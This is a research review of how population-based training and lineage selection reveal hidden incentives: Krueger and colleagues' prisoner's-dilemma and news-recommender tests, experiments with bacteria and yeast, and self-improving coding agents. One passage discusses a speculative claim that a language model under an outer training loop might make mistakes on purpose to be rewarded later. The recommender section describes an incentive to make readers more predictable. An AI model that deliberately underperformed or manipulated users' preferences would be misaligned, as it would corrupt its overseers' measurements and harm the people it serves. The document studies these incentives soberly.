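These results support treating the selection interval as a rough horizon for the outer loop. Doulazmi and colleagues trained Walker2D agents for a billion steps, but PBT selected them on their performance after each million. Chebykin's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (2026), also identifies the interval as a cause of greediness in PBT variants.

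An agent can survive even if its gains arrive after the interval ends, because each comparison replaces only a minority of agents. How late the gains can arrive also depends on how many agents the outer loop overwrites each time and how large the temporary loss is. FIRE PBT allows for later gains without lengthening the interval, by testing how well a successor does when it trains from a parent's weights.

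Shorter intervals had the opposite effect in Krueger and colleagues' simplest tests, where the benefit came on the next step. In the ImageNet experiment, the benefit of a high learning rate came many comparisons later. Frequent selection can therefore spread a trait that initially hurts performance if its benefit comes quickly, and eliminate the trait if the benefit comes late.

Most of this evidence is about training settings, which a network does not choose, rather than strategic behaviour. The humanoid's one-legged run is closer to behaviour, but a better gait earns its reward within the same episode once the agent has learned it. No agent in these experiments could give up reward in one episode to make the next one easier, so the experiments can't show whether selection would teach agents to do that.

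## A test in which population-based training undoes myopia

Krueger and colleagues tested this in small environments where a learner can accept a lower reward at one step to get a higher one at the next. The learner is myopic, so it should never accept the lower reward. It hardly ever did until they added PBT, which changed its behaviour without changing the rewards. They had presented an earlier version of the work with Shane Legg at a 2019 workshop, as *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

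### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the 2020 paper's title is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such changes can be welcome. A collision-warning system is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts, so its predictions fail whenever a driver brakes in time. A news recommender that drives away unpredictable readers also changes its inputs, but its designers wanted better predictions for the readers they had.

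Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often run together when they talk about incentives.

- An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

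The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive stays hidden from a learner that updates only on the current click. PBT can reveal it, because a recommender that happens to have lost its difficult readers will score higher at the next comparison. Even so, PBT might not produce recommenders that drive readers away, because working out which articles repel which readers may be too hard, or ordinary improvements in prediction may raise scores more.

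Hidden incentives are hard to test for. If a learner in a complicated environment never shows a behaviour, the incentive may be hidden, or the learner may lack the capacity, training or luck to learn it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", which in programming are small checks of a single property. The tests are so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. A learner passes only if it ignores the opportunity to improve its future.

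### Playing against one's own last move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the main unit test, a single agent plays the dilemma repeatedly, and the other player's move is always the agent's move from the previous step. The agent's rewards are as follows.

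| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 at the current step, whatever it did before, and raises its reward by 1 at the next. With a discount factor γ, the value of cooperating is therefore γ − 1/2, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agent's learning rule should lead it to defect. Over a long run, an agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, which is worse than the average of 0 for one that always cooperates.

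The agent observes nothing, and its whole policy is one number, θ, which a standard formula turns into a probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues drew each agent's starting θ at random, so that agents initially cooperated half the time on average. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a basic learning rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

PBT applied truncation selection every T steps and varied the learning rates. An agent's fitness was its reward on the last of those T steps. Neither loop summed rewards across steps.

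Without PBT, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues ran PBT with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and with several intervals. Agents often failed the test, meaning they cooperated more than they defected, but only when the population was large and the interval was short.

A second unit test used a learner that makes predictions. At each step it guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and training penalises the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimises the expected error at that step. But if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. (The paper's introduction has the two numbers the other way round from its experimental section and figure.) Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier. As in the first test, ordinary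 training passed and PBT with large populations often failed.

### Why short intervals and large populations matter

Cooperation pays off after one step, so a longer interval mainly gives the inner loop more time to teach every agent to defect. If q is an agent's current probability of defecting and η is its learning rate, REINFORCE raises θ at each step by an average of

η · q(1 − q) / 2,

where the 1/2 is the immediate gain from defecting. Take an agent that cooperates 90% of the time and has the highest starting learning rate in the experiments, 1.0. Leaving chance aside, it will still cooperate about 84% of the time after 10 steps, but only about 3% of the time after 100. With an interval of 100 steps, PBT would have few such cooperators left to copy.

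The same agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would still cooperate 84% of the time after 100 steps. PBT copies learning rates along with θ, so it may preserve cooperation partly by favouring agents that learn slowly.

Krueger and colleagues explain the effect of population size by saying that a large population is more likely to include an exceptional cooperator, which PBT can then copy. With random starting values, the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the best of 100 and 96% for the best of 1,000. The formula above also implies that the inner loop changes extreme agents slowly, since its push towards defecting is a quarter as strong at 96% cooperation as at 82%.

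### How a comparison after one step can favour cooperation

With an interval of a single step, PBT compares agents on one reward, and cooperating on that step only lowers it. The comparison can still favour cooperators, because they have usually cooperated on the previous step too, which raises their current reward.

Suppose that in a population of 100 agents, half cooperate 90% of the time and the other half cooperate 10% of the time. The table gives the expected number of agents in each situation at a typical step.

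| Previous move, present move | Reward | Cooperative half | Defecting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | −1/2 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The top 20 agents are the nine that earned 1/2 and eleven of those that earned 0, so about 15 come from the cooperative half. By the same arithmetic, about 15 of the bottom 20 come from the defecting half. When PBT overwrites the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20, the number of cooperative agents rises from 50 to about 61. This happens in one round of selection, while the inner loop has had only one step to push agents toward defection.

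An agent earns the highest reward by cooperating and then defecting, so a new defector in a cooperative population does very well at first. Krueger and colleagues trace what happens next in an example with five agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. There is no inner loop, and PBT copies the best agent over the worst after every step. All five are cooperating and earning 0 when agent 1 switches to defecting. The first two rows below follow their example, and the others continue it by the same rules, with ties broken arbitrarily.

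| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator |
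| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator |

By step 7 all five agents are cooperating again. A defector earns 1/2 only once, because from then on it plays against its own defection. It can therefore be the best agent in the population only once, and is among the worst afterwards.

Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle repeats after the second step. This description fits larger populations better than a population of five. Among 100 agents, a new defector is copied about once on average before PBT overwrites it. The copy usually replaces a cooperator, whose last move lets the copy earn 1/2 too. Defection can therefore pass from agent to agent for some time without becoming common.

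Step 4 also shows a drawback of copying. PBT replaces the agent but leaves its environment unchanged, so a new cooperator starts out facing its predecessor's defection and earns −1. It ranks last at the next comparison, but another cooperator will probably overwrite it, so the lineage loses nothing.

### Separating the two mechanisms

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms by which PBT reveals the incentive to cooperate. PBT may optimise over a longer time scale than the inner loop, or it may pick up the correlation between an agent's present policy and its past moves. They ran a control experiment for each mechanism, using an algorithm that has one property but not the other.

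Another experiment isolated the longer time scale by replacing PBT with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Compared with constant defection, cooperating on all T steps loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1 within the period, because the last act of cooperation is rewarded only after the period ends. The net gain is T/2 − 1, which is negative for one step, zero for two and positive from three onwards. In the experiment, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. An outer loop can therefore undo myopia without copying or selection if it maximises reward over a long enough period.

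To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and changed the inner loop to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except on one step in ten, when it acted at random. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average reward the action has brought so far. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so cooperating usually earns it 0, while an agent that mostly defects usually earns −1/2.

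In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time but repeatedly switched to defecting and back. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its estimated value of defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the estimate for defecting falls below the one for cooperating and it switches back.

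In these runs both estimates stayed close to −0.07, which is enough to work out how often the agent cooperated. An estimate of −0.07 for cooperating means that 7% of its cooperative moves followed a defection. The same estimate for defecting means that 43% of its defections followed a cooperative move. The agent must switch in one direction as often as in the other, so if it cooperates on a share c of steps,

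0.07c = 0.43(1 − c), which gives c = 86%.

This agrees with the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed in several of the runs.

The Q-learning result depends on an artificial start. The researchers initialized each agent as if it had earned −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and they set its previous move to cooperation. The agent therefore began with a low estimated value for defecting, in a state where cooperating did not visibly reduce its reward. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, which persisted even when runs were extended from the usual 3,000 steps to 50,000. It does not suggest that Q-learning agents would often start cooperating by themselves.

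Later theory helps explain why the agent kept switching. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards can depend on their own policy, as when another party predicts what they will do. They proved that an agent that learns values for its actions can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose chosen actions are the best available to an agent following that policy. In the dilemma, constant defection is ratifiable but constant cooperation is not, because an agent that always cooperates would get 1/2 instead of 0 by defecting. The dilemma resembles the problems that Bell and colleagues studied, and consistent with their result, its Q-learning agents either settled on defection or never settled.

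*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats this theorem as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. PBT does this crudely by ranking agents on their actual results, including the consequences of their earlier moves, without checking whether defecting would have earned more at a given step. A population can therefore remain cooperative even though every agent in it could gain immediately by defecting.

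The controls do not measure how much each mechanism contributes to PBT's effect, and the mechanisms are hard to separate in this test. PBT scored only the last reward of an interval, which combines the gain from one move with the loss from the next. Even at long intervals, that score favours cooperation only because the same policy tends to make both moves.

### What a private environment contributes

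The dilemma is an easy case for the outer loop. An agent's tendency to cooperate is a single number that PBT copies exactly. Cooperating gives up some reward now and returns twice as much one step later. Each agent trains in its own copy of the environment with no opponents, so no rival can share the benefit or learn to exploit a cooperator. A league of StarCraft agents has none of these features.

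The agents also have no foresight, because a single probability cannot represent the next step. The test therefore shows that selection can produce behaviour with a longer horizon than the inner loop's even in agents that cannot plan.

*ai mistake seeding*, an online post, speculatively applies similar reasoning to language models, which are much more capable. It describes a model in training that scores higher for correcting its own mistakes than for answering correctly from the start. Training that rewards only the last response gives the model no reason to make the earlier mistakes, but the post suggests that an outer loop over several stages of training, such as a population-based one, could favour giving up reward in one stage to gain more in a later one. The dilemma supports the general point about outer loops, but it is far from showing that a language model would make mistakes on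 purpose.

With context swapping, no learner keeps its own copy of the environment. The learners rotate through the copies in a fixed order, spending one step in each, so cooperating still lowers a learner's reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. If two learners arrive in equally good copies and only one defects, the defector always scores higher.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT. It also worked in the two control experiments. With swapping, no Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time.

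The exception was small populations with short intervals between comparisons. In these, 10 learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Luck may be part of the reason. Under swapping, the previous occupant's move changes a learner's reward by 1, while its own move changes it by only 1/2, so a cooperator can easily rank near the top by chance. Its lineage then needs few lucky rounds to fill a population of ten. A cooperator's copy may also happen to replace the learner that follows it round the environments, which keeps the benefit of its cooperation in the lineage. This happens about one time in nine with 10 learners, but one time in 999 with 1,000. Krueger and colleagues did not test either explanation.

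### The news recommender

The third environment is a rough model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. One reader visits at each step. A small neural network predicts which article the reader will choose and puts that article at the top of the page. Two things then change.

- The *loyalty* of that type of reader changes in proportion to their interest in the top article, so the site attracts more of the readers it satisfies.
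- Their *interest* in the top article's topic goes up, and the model then rescales their interests, so the other topics lose ground.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both sets. In each trial they trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the readership. Where it was used, PBT compared the recommenders every ten steps by prediction accuracy and replaced the worse networks with copies of the better ones. It varied no settings, so copying was its only effect.

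With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, readers' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. In a typical run, one type of reader made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. These results held under other settings as long as the site began with a fairly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Some of this change would happen without hidden incentives, because an accurate recommender shows people what they already like, which in this model makes them like it more. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The PBT recommenders changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

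Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because accurate recommendations narrow readers' interests, and readers with narrow interests are easier to predict. Two recommenders may both reach 70% accuracy, one through better predictions and the other because its readers have become more uniform. The second will show more change in its readers, whatever the reason for that change.

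Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a more direct test of PBT's contribution. They rebuilt the simulation, ran it with 100 random seeds and changed only the score PBT used to compare recommenders. One version scored each recommender as if its readers still had their original interests. Another used the interests readers would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each type's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step. In all three, recommenders gained no advantage in the comparison from having made their readers more predictable. Increases in loyalty still counted, because the researchers considered it fair to win readers with good service.

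All three versions reduced the drift in readers' interests compared with ordinary PBT, at about the same accuracy and with less than 15% more training time. Changes in loyalty were much the same as before. All the runs used the same inner loop, so the extra drift under ordinary PBT must have come from what the outer loop rewarded. This is better evidence than the comparison at equal accuracy, but it comes from the same artificial model of readers.

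Context swapping did not work in this environment. Krueger and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readership changed under PBT, and that without PBT it mainly slowed learning. They consider it unsuitable here because the 20 readerships grow apart, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. In the rerun by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, swapping at first reduced the change in readership by slowing learning, but later increased it, because recommenders trained on many different readerships became more accurate and so reinforced their readers' tastes more strongly.

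According to the rerun paper, rotation can weaken the incentive but not remove it, because each learner eventually returns to a copy it has used before. This does no harm in the dilemma, where only the most recent move matters and another learner has made it. But a readership accumulates the effects of every recommendation, so when a recommender returns after 20 steps, some of its earlier influence on the readers remains and it can benefit from that.

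Correcting the score avoids these problems but requires an estimate of how readers would have changed under other recommendations. That change can be calculated in a simulation. On a real site, experiments alone generally cannot measure the change when effects build up over many steps, so designers would have to rely on assumptions about their readers.

Even a perfect correction would leave some drift in readers' interests. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt replaced the recommender with one that chose articles at random, those interests still changed, because people in this model grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often and so changes their interests more, whether or not its training rewards it for the change.

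## Bacteria selected by lineage: when the ability to adapt is rewarded

The benefit in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma came after a single step, but the delay was much longer in an experiment with bacteria. A mutation that was no better than its alternatives in one tube helped a cell's descendants in the next tube, days later, by increasing their *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

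### Eighty switches between two forms

In an unshaken tube of broth, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can take two forms. One makes large amounts of cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, while the other makes none. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. A mat allows mutants that make no cellulose to spread. These mutants use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mutants that can colonise the surface.

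Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made each lineage's survival depend on repeating this cycle. They used four groups of eight lineages. For each lineage, they started a tube from a single mat-forming colony, waited six days, then spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies without cellulose. They started the next tube from one such colony, and the bacteria had three days to produce mat-formers again. If a plate held no colony of the required form, the lineage died and was replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

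A single mutant cell was rarely enough to pass. Because of the dilution, one colony on the plate represented about 40 million cells in the tube after the six-day phase and about 480 million after the three-day phase. One mutant cell needs 25 to 29 doublings to reach those numbers, so mutants had to arise early or often.

The experiment took three years, and one group went through 80 switches. The article gives that group's time in the tubes as 720 days, but 40 phases of six days and 40 of three days add up to 360 days.

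All four groups would have died out early if survivors had not replaced the lineages that failed. One died out anyway at the 48th switch. In two others, the successful lineages had lost a DNA-repair gene, which raised the mutation rate across their whole genome at least 300-fold. Only the fourth group evolved a high mutation rate confined to the part of the genome where it helped. In that group, the researchers traced 548 mutations in 84 genes.

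### A repeat that works as a switch

Mutations in one gene, *pflu0185*, caused 306 of the fourth group's 520 successful switches. The gene's protein breaks down a molecule that turns on cellulose production, so disabling the gene produces a mat-former and repairing it reverses the change. In 186 of those 306 switches, the mutation added or removed copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene.

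Cells read the letters of a gene in threes. Seven extra letters shift every group of three that follows, so the cell can no longer make a working protein. Removing those seven letters repairs the gene. Adding two more copies of them also repairs it, because the gene then has 21 extra letters, which is divisible by three.

| Extra copies | Extra letters | Gene | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works | No cellulose |
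| 1 | 7 | Broken | Mat-former |
| 2 | 14 | Broken | Mat-former |
| 3 | 21 | Works | No cellulose |

Repeats also make further changes more likely. While a cell copies its DNA, the two strands can separate briefly and rejoin one repeat out of place, which adds or drops a copy. With one extra copy, mutations that shift the reading of this gene were about 450 times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five, more than 10,000 times. As switching by repeats became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

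Before the repeat spread, 24 mutations in or near the gene had switched the lineage back and forth in other ways. Some weakened the protein, and others compensated by making cells read the gene more often, until they read it 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to mutation, so this probably made the first extra copy more likely.

### Why competition between cells is not enough

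Suppose two cells in a tube without mats each acquire a mutation that breaks the gene. One gains an extra repeat, while the other loses a large piece of the gene.

1. Both cells now build mats. They multiply about equally well, because it makes no difference in this tube how a cell came to produce cellulose.
2. The researchers pick one colony. If it carries the repeat, every cell in the next tube starts with the repeat. If it carries the deletion, every cell starts with the deletion. The two types are no longer in the same tube, so one can't outgrow the other.
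3. The next tube has to produce cells without cellulose. Cells with the repeat can drop it, but cells with the deletion can't restore the missing piece and need a rarer mutation elsewhere.
4. If the lineage with the deletion fails, a copy of a surviving lineage takes its place. Only then does the repeat's future usefulness increase its numbers.

Selection among cells favoured the repeat only because it broke the gene, which a deletion does equally well. Lineages that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages that inherited any other mutation.

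In a follow-up experiment with a stricter deadline, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died at the second. Other lineages made it by gaining copies, and their descendants lasted to the end. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average and as many as 16. On the original schedule, lineages had kept falling back to a single copy, probably because large populations with several days to grow produced enough mutants without extra copies.

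Competition between cells may have contributed to the result. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) points out that, in a related experiment, a cell that switches early leaves more descendants in its tube and is more likely to found the next one. A high switching rate can therefore give a cell some advantage within a single tube.

Each mutation that led to the repeat benefited the cell immediately, and Barnett and colleagues consider this essential to the outcome. Selection among lineages acted on mutations that had similar immediate benefits but different long-term effects. The experiment leaves open whether such selection could preserve a trait that makes its carrier worse off at first.

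### A competition that favoured early fitness

In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) let more than 300 natural strains of baker's yeast compete in the same culture. They tracked each strain's share of the population by its DNA barcode. They ran 20 replicates in each of six growth media and moved 1/250 of every culture to fresh medium every two days. The longest runs lasted 91 transfers, or about 720 generations.

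In two media, one strain took over all 20 replicates within five transfers, and the team ended those runs early. In the other four, a strain counted as a finalist if it made up at least 1% of any replicate at the end. Each medium had between one and five finalists, all from the top 5% in initial fitness (roughly 15 strains).

Initial fitness did not determine the final ranking of these leading strains. In one medium with five finalists, the ranking began to change after about 30 transfers, and different strains won in different replicates. One strain had fallen below 0.1% of the population before it rose sharply, apparently because of a new mutation. Most of the evolved finalists also outcompeted their own ancestors. Adaptation therefore helped determine which leading strain won, but no strain that started out far less fit than the leaders overtook them.

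Strains that grew slowly at the start had little opportunity to adapt. If a strain's share shrinks by 10% per generation, it falls about 4,600-fold in ten transfers, leaving few cells in which a useful mutation could occur. Khristich and colleagues acknowledge that uncompetitive strains disappeared within a few transfers, with almost no chance to show how well they could adapt. They also say that 20 replicates are too few to detect small differences in evolvability.

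The bacterial lineages grew in separate tubes and faced a pass-or-fail test, so a slow-growing lineage survived as long as it produced the required form in time. The yeast strains shared a culture, and their medium never changed, which made the ability to adapt repeatedly less valuable.

A strain that starts slightly less fit can still win by adapting faster. Palmer and Feldman (2012), in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, discuss two strains from a long-running experiment with *E. coli*. One was initially 6.3% fitter, but after 883 generations the other was 2.1% fitter, and this reversal occurred consistently when researchers repeated the evolution. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, appear to describe the same pair but give differences of 4.4% and 1.4%.

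Ferrare and Good's theory estimates how far ahead selection can reach in such cases. In a large population without sex, many beneficial mutations compete at once, and a lineage has to acquire several more before it takes over. Let x be the fitness lead of the best individuals over the average, and s the benefit of a typical mutation. A lineage that starts among the best needs about

x / s

further mutations to win. If x is 6% and s is 1%, that makes six. A trait that increases the benefit of those six mutations can spread even if it has an initial cost, but what happens after the takeover has no influence on it. Ferrare and Good call this a "limited horizon". By their estimate, a mutation that rules out all further adaptation can still spread if its immediate benefit is at least 0.4x, or 2.4% in this example.

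### The probability of still being there

Palmer and Feldman propose measuring a lineage's success by its *k-survivability*, the probability that it avoids extinction for k generations. For a lineage that is alive at generation t,

k-survivability = P(alive at generation t + k, given alive at generation t).

To estimate it, researchers can repeat an experiment many times and count how often the lineage survives.

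Evolvability is only one influence on this probability. A lineage that could produce excellent variants might die before they appear because its present members are poorly adapted. It may also produce so many harmful variants that the useful ones do not save it. A lineage can also lower its risk by spreading out. If each tube independently has a 26% chance of failing at the next switch, a lineage in one tube has a 74% chance of surviving, while a lineage in two has a 93% chance. Taking over a dead neighbour's tube therefore improves survivability without improving the ability to switch.

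The choice of k matters too. If we count switches instead of generations, a single tube's line of descent has a 74% chance of surviving one switch at the early death rate in the bacterial experiment, and a 90% chance at the later rate. Over ten switches, the chances fall to about 5% and 35%.

One of Palmer and Feldman's simulations shows that the lineage quickest to adapt may not last. Seven lineages, with mutation rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, shared a population of 100,000. The environment stayed constant, and all seven started with the wrong version of a gene for it. The lineage with the highest rate found the right version first and took an early lead, and by generation 200 the two with the lowest rates had almost always died out. But the early leader kept mutating back to the wrong version and died out around generation 2,000. The lineage with a rate of 1 in 10,000 eventually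 dominated.

In a population of a million whose environment instead switched back and forth, the winning mutation rate was about one divided by the average number of generations between switches. Lineages with lower rates adapted too slowly after each switch, and those with higher rates lost too many well-adapted members before the next switch.

### Conditions for rewarding a later benefit

The bacterial repeat was useful because the same two challenges kept returning. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) tested how much such recurrence matters, using computer programs that copy themselves and earn extra running time for performing certain tasks. Two environments rewarded different sets of tasks. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers made every possible change of one or two instructions to the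 most common program in each run and counted how many of the resulting mutants were perfectly suited to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of suitable mutants |
|---|---|
| Alternates every 30 generations | About 45,800 |
| Alternates every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Changes at random every 30 generations | 16 |
| Stays in the first state | 1 |

Switching every three generations also worked less well than switching every 30. But recurrence does not guarantee the result. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) reports simulations in which the selection regime alone was not enough to predict whether evolvability would increase. Only one of Barnett and colleagues' four groups evolved the repeat.

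Whole lineages also have to die and make room for others. If every bacterial lineage had kept its tube regardless of results, those with the repeat could not have spread to other tubes. The timing of replacement matters as well. If the researchers had replaced lineages based on how well they grew immediately after the gene broke, the repeat and the deletion would have scored about the same. The difference appeared only because both lineages lasted until the next switch.

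PBT's copy step also replaces some lineages with others, but it usually compares current scores on an unchanging task, so it is closer to the yeast competition. FIRE PBT is more like the bacterial experiment because it scores weights by how well a successor trains.

The comparison with bacteria has limits. Mutations occur whether or not they help, while gradient learning changes a network to raise its reward, so it works against habits that lower reward between copy steps. PBT also has far fewer generations and candidates. A run may include only a few dozen rounds of copying among tens of networks, whereas a single tube contained many millions of cells in which a rare mutation could arise.

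## Coding agents chosen by their descendants' results

In the bacterial experiment, selection could favour the useful repeat only after lineages without it had died. Some systems that build coding agents are more direct and score an agent on how well its descendants do. FIRE PBT applied a similar idea to network weights by testing how well a successor trained when it started from them.

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code until it has fixed a bug or written a function. An agent can also edit its own program, and the edited copy is its child. The language model's weights stay frozen, so children inherit only code, and these systems have no inner loop. Failing a task doesn't change an agent, and a trait lasts until a descendant edits it out.

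### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its search starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The search then repeats the following steps 80 times.

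1. The outer loop picks a parent from the *archive*, the collection of agents kept so far.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. The strongest agents may face further tasks.
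5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

About half of the children passed the last step. To choose a parent, the outer loop gives each agent a weight and picks at random in proportion:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

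The archive never overwrites an agent, so a drop in score makes new descendants less likely but does not end the lineage. Two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, and PBT might have overwritten them. The selection rule tolerates such drops but does not reward an agent for its descendants' later gains, because their scores have no effect on a parent's weight and each working child lowers it.

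Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real problems in Python projects, and in Polyglot it has to solve programming exercises in several languages. The table gives the best agent's score on subsets of each.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
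| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent only, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified should be read with some caution. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

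The third row tests greedy selection, the method *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) used in its system, SICA. SICA always builds on the best agent so far, judged by benchmark score, speed and cost. In Zhang and colleagues' test, greedy selection scored about ten percentage points lower than the full system on SWE-bench Verified and about eight points lower on Polyglot. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, which made repeats expensive. On Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck.

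The best agents had learned to replace a chosen piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best one. Some of these gains carried over to other language models. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run gained only about one point when Zhang and colleagues ran it on either of two Claude models.

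### Clade metaproductivity

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at editing itself. But some changes, such as adding a long list of special cases, might help an agent solve tasks while making its code harder to improve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call the gap between an agent's score and its potential for self-improvement the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". They propose to judge an agent by its clade (the agent and its descendants), a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley.

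*Clade metaproductivity* (CMP) is the score that the best member of an agent's clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. For an agent a in the current family tree T,

CMP(T, a) = expected value of max U(a′), over all a′ in the clade of a when the search ends,

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves. The average is over the ways the search could continue if a has the next child. This form assumes that the designers choose the final agent by its true score. If they choose by some other measure, CMP uses the score of the clade member that this measure would pick.

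CMP depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade).

A test passed by a great-grandchild counts as much as one passed by the agent itself. The estimate averages all these results, whereas CMP concerns the best member. To bring the two closer, the search gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so their results make up more of the average.

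The search then has to balance lineages that look good against those it has barely tested. It uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

with passes and failures counted over the agent's clade. The agent with the highest number has the next child. The draws fall between 0 and 1, usually near the clade's pass rate, and vary less as tests accumulate. The factor τ starts at 1 and rises as the budget runs out, which makes the later choices less random.

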